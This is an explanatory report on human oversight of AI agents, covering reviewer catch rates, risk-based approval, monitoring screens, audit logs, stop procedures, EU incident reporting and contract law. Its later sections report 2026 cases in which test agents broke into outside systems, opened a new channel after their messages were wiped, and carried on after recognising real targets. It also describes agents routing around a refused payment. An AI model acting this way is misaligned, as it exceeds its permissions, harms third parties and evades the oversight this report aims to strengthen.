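In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied subtler faults. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Everyone received feedback, so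 the improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

The participants didn't know when they had missed something. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the difference does not show that doubling review time would double a company's catch rate.

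A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who has just caught a forged invoice may go back to approving invoices without checking them carefully after a few good ones.

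Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners resolved 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. The purchasing company should therefore choose a reviewer who knows its suppliers and prices over one who uses AI tools every day.

Better displays have helped less than one might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants had a web-browsing agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed.

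The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Earlier, several people had accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A tidy summary of how the purchasing agent chose a supplier could likewise lead a manager to approve a bad choice.

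### Five ways to use a reviewer's time

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A person sees everything | Too many prompts for anyone to read | Decisions in seconds; users switch the prompts off |
| Approve by risk class | Attention goes to the costly actions | Depends on the right classes | Expensive faults in a class nobody reviews |
| Approve a plan once | One decision instead of dozens | The agent may depart from the plan | Actions the plan doesn't mention |
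| Check a sample afterwards | Cheap, and causes no delay | Too late for anything irreversible | The same fault keeps turning up, or nobody can undo it |
| Let another model screen first | Fast, and does not tire | May share the agent's blind spots | It passes faults that people find later |

Approving every action may suit an agent that acts ten times a day, or one in its first week, when the company is still learning what it does. When an agent takes hundreds of actions a day, people stop reading the approval prompts.

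*Approval by risk class* usually depends on how easily the company can undo an action, which people may judge differently. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer sorted 148 software tools into five classes of reversibility and agreed with the draft classification on only 75. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could undo the action and whether an outsider might already have seen the result. The reviewer also approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them, which is a weak form of review. A company should write down its reasons for each classification so that a second person can challenge them.

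The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) indicate that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. An approval also covers only the effects the prompt describes. If the purchasing agent asks Maria to approve a €1,200 software order without mentioning that it renews automatically, she approves the price without considering next year's bill.

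*Plan approval* seems to get more attention from reviewers. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may reject sound plans because they want the work done differently. Plan approval works best if software can compare what the agent does with what the plan allows. Software can enforce a plan to "order up to 40 boxes of paper from these three suppliers by Friday", but a plan to "restock the office" is too vague to enforce.

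*Sampling* takes little work and can reveal systematic faults. But if 2% of orders are faulty, a reviewer who checks six a day and misses nothing will find a faulty one about every eight days. The company should choose some of its sample deliberately, such as the first order from every new supplier.

*Screening by a second model* is spreading quickly. In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that agents in production use relied mainly on approval of individual commands, and described screening that adapts to risk as still confined to academic research. Three months later, Anthropic began making such screening the default for most Claude Code users. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

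Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Reading files needs no check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the developer can review and reverse them. A separate model checks everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

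In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this screen blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused 6 of the 116 it let through. A tired reviewer checking the commands that got through would therefore have added very little, although someone who saw only a few difficult cases might do better.

The screen performed less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic used 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the model missed 17% of them. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its figures also don't apply to purchasing, where the typical fault is a wrong price or quantity, which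 a screen for dangerous commands isn't designed to block.

Under any of these arrangements, the company must also decide what happens after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task when a person denies a request. If the manager refuses to pay an invoice, the agent might pay it in two parts or by card. The payment software should lock the invoice itself, so that the refusal applies to every way of paying it.

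### Should people still approve individual actions?

Many security practitioners want to move away from human-in-the-loop review. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa of Google Cloud, who told a conference in March that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defence processes during an attack by agents. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* says, in an example from aerospace and defence, that a strategy "has already failed" if security depends on a person noticing a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log. It says people should audit the agent's guardrails instead of its individual transactions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported similar views in August.

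Regulators still ask for human approval where harm is hard to reverse, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance and the IMDA's framework. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the August conference also called for human oversight of high-risk actions. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* describes an emerging model in which an agent needs a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, deploys code or opens sensitive data.

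The two sides disagree less than it seems because they mostly have different actions in mind. An agent that suspects a break-in can lock an account within a second, and someone can unlock it later, so the lock doesn't need prior approval. A €40,000 payment can wait until a manager is available to approve it. The difficult cases are both urgent and irreversible, as when an agent has to halt a chemical process to contain an attack. Approval may come too late in these cases, so the company has to rely on limits set in advance or keep the agent away from the task.

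The EU AI Act's oversight duty in Article 14 has prompted a similar debate. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum by the developer of an open-source oversight tool, argues that every consequential action needs a recorded decision to allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person, and that people should review only the few risky ones. Another member replied that the company should first justify letting the agent read, export and delete data at all. This is the better starting point for most companies, because nobody has to review actions that the agent has no permission to take. Neither contributor speaks for the Commission.

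The experiments also weaken part of the regulators' position, because a rule that only requires a signature gives little protection if reviewers catch 14% of dangerous commands. A supervisor who asks a company to have people approve irreversible actions should also ask what share of faults those people catch, in line with Green's demand for evidence.

### The purchasing agent's 80 consequential actions

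Of the purchasing agent's 600 daily actions, 80 have consequences: 60 small orders, 15 larger orders or payments, and 5 setup changes. The earlier estimate allowed one minute per action, which was enough time to read it but not to verify it. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 600 would take 30 hours a day, the work of almost four full-time reviewers. Checking only the 80 would take four hours.

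If we also assume that 2% of the 80 are faulty, there are 1.6 faults a day. A tired reviewer who catches 20% lets 1.28 through, and a focused one who catches 60% lets 0.64 through. Over 250 working days, that is 320 missed faults compared with 160. Both catch rates are assumptions. The 20% falls between Anthropic's 13.6% and the 28% in the first round of the programming study. The 60% is higher than the 51% in the second round, so it may be optimistic.

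The reviewer might stay focused more easily with a shorter queue. Suppose the change board handles the setup changes, and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 15 larger orders and payments and leaves the small orders alone. This takes two and a half hours. Assume that a fault in a small order costs €50 on average, since the company can often return the goods, and a fault in a larger one costs €2,000:

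| Arrangement | Small-order faults missed per day | Larger faults missed per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired reviewer checks all 75 | 0.96 | 0.24 | €528 |
| Focused reviewer checks all 75 | 0.48 | 0.12 | €264 |
| Focused reviewer checks only the 15 larger ones | 1.20 | 0.12 | €300 |

The focused reviewer with the short queue misses more faults a day than the tired one with the long queue (1.32 compared with 1.20), but those missed faults cost much less. With these catch rates, the short queue is cheaper whenever a larger fault costs more than twice as much as a small one. The company can use another half hour to sample six small orders, including any from a supplier the agent added that day.

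All of this depends on the reviewer staying focused, which may get harder over the years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them, because people no longer do the work themselves. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from general AI use, so it is unclear how quickly someone who checks orders would lose these skills. Their remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses, and keeping up their knowledge of the underlying work. Maria could place a few orders a day without the agent, which would also keep her familiar with current prices.

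### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The company can measure its reviewers' actual catch rate by planting errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known faults into the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. For the purchasing agent, the test could work like this:

1. Copy real orders and invoices from past months and put one fault in each, such as a changed account number, a repeated invoice or a price with two digits swapped.
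2. Add one faulty copy a day to the ordinary queue without marking it. Vary the time, so that some arrive at the end of the day or after a long run of correct items.
3. Make sure that nothing happens if the reviewer approves one. The payment software must not send the money, and the supplier must not receive an email.
4. Record the decision, the time it took and which documents the reviewer opened.
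5. Add some items that look odd but are correct. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
6. Show the reviewer the result soon afterwards.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a careful version of such a test for an AI reviewer of financial summaries. Each draft contains either no planted error or exactly one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or another company. The experimenters know every correct figure, so software can score the result without anyone's judgement. They also count how often the reviewer looks up a source, which measures effort separately from success. The purchasing company could likewise count how often its reviewer opens the delivery record.

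One planted fault a day gives about 20 results a month, which is too few for a precise estimate. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. But 20 results are enough to tell a very poor rate from a decent one. A reviewer who catches 20% of faults on average would catch eight or more out of 20 only about 3% of the time, and one who catches 60% would catch fewer than eight only about 2% of the time. The company could therefore treat any month with fewer than eight catches as a warning.

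The result will probably overstate somewhat how well reviewers catch real errors, because reviewers who know that tests occur may look harder, and a planted fault is often cruder than a real forgery. The company should still tell reviewers in advance that it runs such tests, though not when, because secret tests would damage trust and the extra alertness is useful in itself.

To learn why reviewers miss faults, the company can give a colleague the same items with plenty of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests this comparison for cases from past activity. If the colleague catches 90% of the faults and the reviewer catches 30%, the queue is probably too long, and the company should cap the number of reviews per day and pause low-priority work when the queue exceeds that cap. If both miss the same faults, more time won't help. The screen may not show the information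 they need, or the fault may be one that people rarely notice, such as a single changed digit in an account number. The automatic comparison with the number on file is a better check for a changed digit.

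## Records, stopping the agent and reporting incidents

Some wrong actions will get through however well the company tests its reviewers. The company then has to find out what the agent did, stop it if necessary, and decide whom to tell. All of this depends on records the company was already keeping when the mistake happened.

### What a record has to show

Suppose the purchasing agent still runs under a single account and pays the €9,400 invoice from the parcel tracker's forged delivery report. To reconstruct the payment, an investigator needs to know who instructed the agent, which permission it used, which version was running, which tools it called, what it had read, and what changed outside the company. An ordinary log covers only part of this:

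| | Ordinary entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 10:06, payment of €9,400 to supplier 417 | The same, as step 9 of task 3308 |
| Instruction | Not recorded | Maria, 8:02: "pay the invoices due this week" |
| Actor | Purchasing agent | Invoice helper, which the purchasing agent started at 10:01 |
| Permission | Authorised | Payments up to €10,000 to bank accounts on file |
| Version | Not recorded | Setup 212, with the version of the language model |
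| Tools and inputs | Payment software | Payment software; invoice 8831; delivery report from the parcel tracker, sender not verified |
| Effect outside | Successful | Money sent to an account that the agent put on file at 10:05; bank reference for a recall |

The ordinary entry would pass most audits because it shows a known account, a valid permission and a successful payment, but it would not lead an investigator to the parcel tracker. The better entry shows that the bank account was one minute old and that the agent had just read an unverified report.

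The software around the agent should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The agent's own explanation may help an investigator but may also be wrong, so it can go in a separate field. Every helper should use the same task number, so one search finds everything done for Maria's request.

Storage is a minor problem. At 600 actions a day, the company would make 150,000 entries in a year of 250 working days, which at five kilobytes each would take up less than one gigabyte. Privacy is a harder problem, so each entry should refer to the delivery report instead of copying its text.

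### How this compares with the AI Act and SP 800-53

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. Control AU-3 in SP 800-53 lists what an audit record must contain.

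| The record should show | AI Act | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who instructed the agent | Not mentioned | AU-3 requires the identities involved, which may be just the agent's account |
| Which permission it used | Not mentioned | Optional extra under AU-3(1) |
| Which version acted | Implied, since logs must help identify substantial modifications | Not in AU-3; the company keeps it in its configuration records |
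| Tools and inputs | Implied where they help identify a risk | AU-3 requires the source of the event |
| What changed outside | Implied by the monitoring purposes | AU-3 requires the outcome, which may be just "successful" |
| How long to keep it | At least six months | The organisation decides (AU-11) |

An auditor can check AU-3 field by field, but an ordinary log entry meets it. Article 12 is less specific about what a log must contain, but stricter about the purpose it must serve. If nobody can identify a risk from a log because the inputs are missing, the provider can hardly claim that the log meets that requirement. Nannini and colleagues list a separate draft standard on AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which may eventually make the article's requirements more precise.

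Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. The self-employed joiner's trouble began with two delivery records in January, and the clerk archived her in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the January entry that explained why she was archived.

### Stopping an agent that has started other work

Switching off the purchasing agent's main program may leave much of its work running. Suppose Maria notices wrong orders at 11:00. By then the agent has started two helpers and scheduled twelve emails for the afternoon. It is also halfway through changing suppliers: it has ordered 40 shelves from a new one but has not yet cancelled the old order. The company would have to:

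1. *Revoke the credentials* of the agent and its helpers. An access token may keep working until it expires, so the ordering system should also check whether the company has revoked it.
2. *Halt the running programs, scheduled jobs and queued emails.* This should happen at the same time as step 1, because an agent that loses one kind of access may try another.
3. *Save the agent's memory, setup and logs* before anyone cleans up.
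4. *List the unfinished tasks*, and complete or cancel each one.
5. *Reverse the effects outside* as far as possible, for example by cancelling orders and asking the bank to recall a payment.

The company can revoke the helpers' credentials only if it knows which helpers exist. A register that records which agent started each helper lets the company do this quickly. Without one, it may have to cut off every agent it runs.

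If Maria stops the agent and does nothing else, the company will still receive 80 shelves. To prevent this, the ordering software can store an undo step, such as cancelling the order, before the agent takes each action. Database engineers call this step a compensating action. An email that sends a confidential price list to a competitor can't be undone, which is a good reason to require approval before the agent sends it.

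How abruptly a company should stop an agent depends on what is going wrong. If the agent is ordering slightly too much paper, it can finish the current task and then pause. If it is paying a forger, the company should cut it off at once, even if this leaves a mess. The company therefore needs two stop functions. It should practise using both and measure how many actions the agent completes after someone triggers each one.

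### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In such a test, a company has its model attack a practice target to find out what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests with fewer safeguards than they use in released products.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets:

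- *Late May.* An internal team sees agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet from tests that should have had no access. The significance of this does not become clear to the people who deal with a related outage in July.
- *10 to 12 July.* Agents looking for solutions to their test tasks get into Hugging Face's systems. They obtain credentials and a limited amount of private data.
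- *16 July.* Hugging Face discloses a breach.
- *19 July.* A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and OpenAI starts to stop the tests.
- *21 July.* Having made the connection the day before, OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement.

OpenAI admits that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response. It calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

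The written reasoning also helped OpenAI reconstruct which agents had influenced others. One agent hesitated because it recognised that an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this for authorisation. A log of commands alone would have shown what the first agent did, but not that it had mistaken the message for permission.

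In early July, OpenAI repaired the internal service the agents were using to communicate, which also wiped their messages. The security team did not stop the behaviour itself, because it did not yet know how far it went. By 8 July the agents had set up a new channel. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the main model and set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

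This is a sensible default because doubt leads to a pause. But half an hour is safer for some agents than for others. In an eight-hour day, the purchasing agent would take about 38 actions in that time, five of them with consequences. Knight Capital's router, at 1,500 orders a second, would have sent 2.7 million orders.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six runs in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

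The worst case exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In all four runs that affected this company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion in another test. Anthropic considers this hopeful but cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. A company can't rely on its agent to stop itself.

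The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have found out what happened in April.

Google disclosed its case on 18 September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a Gemini model mistook the systems of three real companies for part of the test and accessed them. Meta has also reported that an agent hacked a company after it was mistakenly given internet access, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

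Two other OpenAI cases became public long after they happened. In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement in September, after outside researchers had published their findings, but said the agents had used the platform only for harmless tasks.

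The agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and made about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly to message one another. Outside researchers found this too. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, though its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Which reporting clock starts, and when

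Several EU laws require organisations to report incidents, and one event can fall under more than one of them. Makers of connected products have had to report incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) since 11 September 2026. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers important sectors such as energy, transport and health, and DORA covers banks and other financial firms.

| Law | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
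|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | As soon as the link is clear, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| CRA | Manufacturer | Awareness of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident in its product | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the notice for an incident |
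| NIS2 | Organisation in a covered sector | Awareness of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
| DORA | Financial firm | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; update 72 hours later, final report a month after that |
| GDPR | Controller | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours |

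Article 73 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it should matter from December 2027. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. As the website Agent Liability EU points out, this report does not replace a GDPR notification.

Article 55 already applies to the companies behind the most powerful models. The EU's code of practice for these companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines: five days if the incident is a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen if it seriously harms people's health or fundamental rights, the environment or property. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

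Most of these deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of the incident, which with agents can be long after it happened. Anthropic's agents entered the first outside system in April, but the company learned of it in late July. If the five days ran from 24 July, a report on 29 July would have been on time, even though it came at least twelve weeks after the event. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore never miss a reporting deadline.

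It can also be unclear whose awareness starts the reporting clock. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet, which was worrying, but it had not yet seen a break-in at Hugging Face, so the clock for that break-in probably had not started. A company should still decide in advance which signs staff must escalate, and to whom, because a regulator may later argue that the company knew whatever one of its teams knew.

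The forged invoice would probably not trigger any of these reporting deadlines for the purchasing company. Its agent is not high-risk, the company doesn't make software, and €9,400 would rarely be enough for a significant incident under NIS2, even if the company were in a covered sector. If the agent had also sent the joiner's bank details to a stranger, the company might have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

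### Is it an incident if nobody attacked?

An agent can do damage simply by going beyond its task. Most of the definitions are wide enough to include this:

- Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises data or services. The 24-hour warning must state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, which would be pointless if every incident had an attacker.
- DORA covers events that the firm did not plan.
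- The GDPR covers accidental as well as unlawful breaches of security.
- The AI Act covers malfunctions. The law firm Hunton reports that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives "unexpected behaviors" as an example.

The CRA is less clear. It defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. If an agent being tested breaks into a product to get a better score, the product's maker could argue that no malicious actor was involved. The product's users would be just as exposed, so reporting is safer.

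The more important limit is that all these laws require a report only when an incident has some effect. Under the AI Act, a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads directly or indirectly to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the recruitment agent starts rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, that can be a serious incident even without an attacker. But the company does not have to report it to anyone outside if the purchasing agent tries to raise its own spending limit and the software blocks the attempt.

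The wiki case falls between these examples. The agents plainly went beyond their tasks and used someone else's website, but nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable harm, so The Next Web sees no obvious deadline for reporting it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways their developer did not intend, but handled Hugging Face as a security incident. OpenAI admitted that it and other developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

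Reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU about the wiki. The Next Web cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed a report had arrived but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report it. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face but filed no official report on RubyGems. Euractiv thinks the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That week OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

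According to Fortune (2026), no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

Agents run into limits often, so if every overstep were reportable, a regulator could receive thousands of notices about blocked requests and miss the serious incidents. A better threshold would be whether the agent entered or changed someone else's system without permission. This would cover the wiki incident but not the blocked attempt to exceed the spending limit.

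The threshold for treating an event as an incident should be much lower inside the company. NIST's definition of an incident includes violations of an organisation's own security policies. If the purchasing company's policy forbids the agent to change its own permissions, staff must record and investigate the blocked attempt as an incident, even though no law requires a report.

### Does the AI Act reach models still in testing?

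The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the 2026 incidents. However, the Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

The lawyers have a good textual argument. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares quotes, describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident mainly to an internal research model it never intended to release. If the Act's duties begin only when a particular model is placed on the market, they never applied to that one.

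The Commission has a good argument from the law's purpose. Companies test models with reduced safeguards because they don't yet know what the models can do, so the exemption would remove the duties at one of the riskiest times. The Hugging Face case also involved more than the research model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also copied private test data into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already released Sol, it would be harder to argue that the incident involved only unreleased models.

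The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs in its intended use. An agent that gets out of a sealed test by mistake does not fit that definition well, even though it affects real companies.

Gori sees no clear consensus on how far the regulators' powers extend here. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. A court might accept that a company owes these duties for its released models and must therefore manage risks from the research that leads to them. Applying every duty to a model that stays in the laboratory would be a larger step.

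### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can require corrective measures, restrict or withdraw a model in serious cases, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened before that date, which may give the companies another argument against a fine, although the duties have applied since August 2025.

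In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would make the dispute over the exemption part of the case. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents reached any organisations based in the EU. Officially, it has only asked for information and is still assessing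 the replies.

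## When a contract made by software binds the person who deployed it

A company may have to pay for a wrong order even if it has no duty to report it. If the purchasing agent orders unwanted goods in the company's name, the company cannot avoid the contract under the main statutes on automated contracts by arguing that no person there agreed to it. The outcome is less clear when the software has made a serious mistake, and the leading judgments on that question concern much simpler programs than an AI agent.

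### Contracts that no person has read

The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

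Under UETA, an electronic agent is a program or similar automated tool that starts actions or answers electronic messages on its own, with no individual reviewing them or stepping in. An online shop's checkout fits this definition, and so does the purchasing agent. The official comments assume the program stays within its preset instructions. But in 1999 the drafters already thought software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition to include such software.

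Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. In one example from the comments, a computer receives inventory data and issues a purchase order in its owner's name. The purchasing agent does much the same when printer paper runs low.

The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The rule includes no test for when an action is attributable, so a court has to look to the parties' terms and general contract law. The condition would protect the company if a thief's software placed orders in its name. It would probably not help if a stranger's email misled the company's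 own agent, because the company deployed that agent to buy things.

For international business contracts, Article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications contains much the same rule as section 14. A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step the automated systems took.

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, later published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models do. Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the outcome was unexpected.

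The guide lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that rents its purchasing agent from a vendor will therefore normally be the user, even if it does not know about the individual steps the agent takes.

### What the statutes do about errors

Section 10 of UETA has three rules for changes and errors in messages between the parties:

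- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too.
- An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.
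- In all other cases, the parties' contract and general law apply, including the law of mistake.

The second rule protects a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that has no confirmation page. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that people can also use it to undo purchases made by their own shopping agents. The official comments support a narrower reading, in which the rule covers only errors that individuals make themselves. If the electronic agent makes the error, the first or third rule applies. A company whose own agent gets a quantity wrong will therefore usually have to rely on the law of mistake.

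Article 8 of the Model Law deals with unexpected actions directly. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, as well as systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. UNCITRAL made it optional because it thought existing law could handle such cases and worried that a separate rule might interfere with that law. Countries can leave the article out when they enact the Model Law, and parties can agree to a different rule.

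The first condition may be hard for companies that use AI agents to meet, since they know that agents sometimes make mistakes. If the purchasing company's own tests showed that the agent misreads one quantity in 500, a supplier could argue that a wrong quantity was to be expected. The guide records a view more favorable to the company, in which an action is unexpected if the user, knowing of it from the outset, would have refused the contract or agreed only to fundamentally different terms. By that standard, a particular error could be unexpected even if the company knew that errors happen.

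### An insurer and its computer, 1969

Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance with State Farm lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Without that information, a computer there issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

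In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because a computer had produced the notice automatically. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled against it. A claims adjuster and a claims superintendent knew about the accident by 6 October, but the notice still went out on 10 October, and State Farm did not tell Bockhorst that he had no cover until 18 November. The court treated what one part of the company knew as known to the whole company. It also wrote that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and blamed the staff for not giving the computer the relevant facts.

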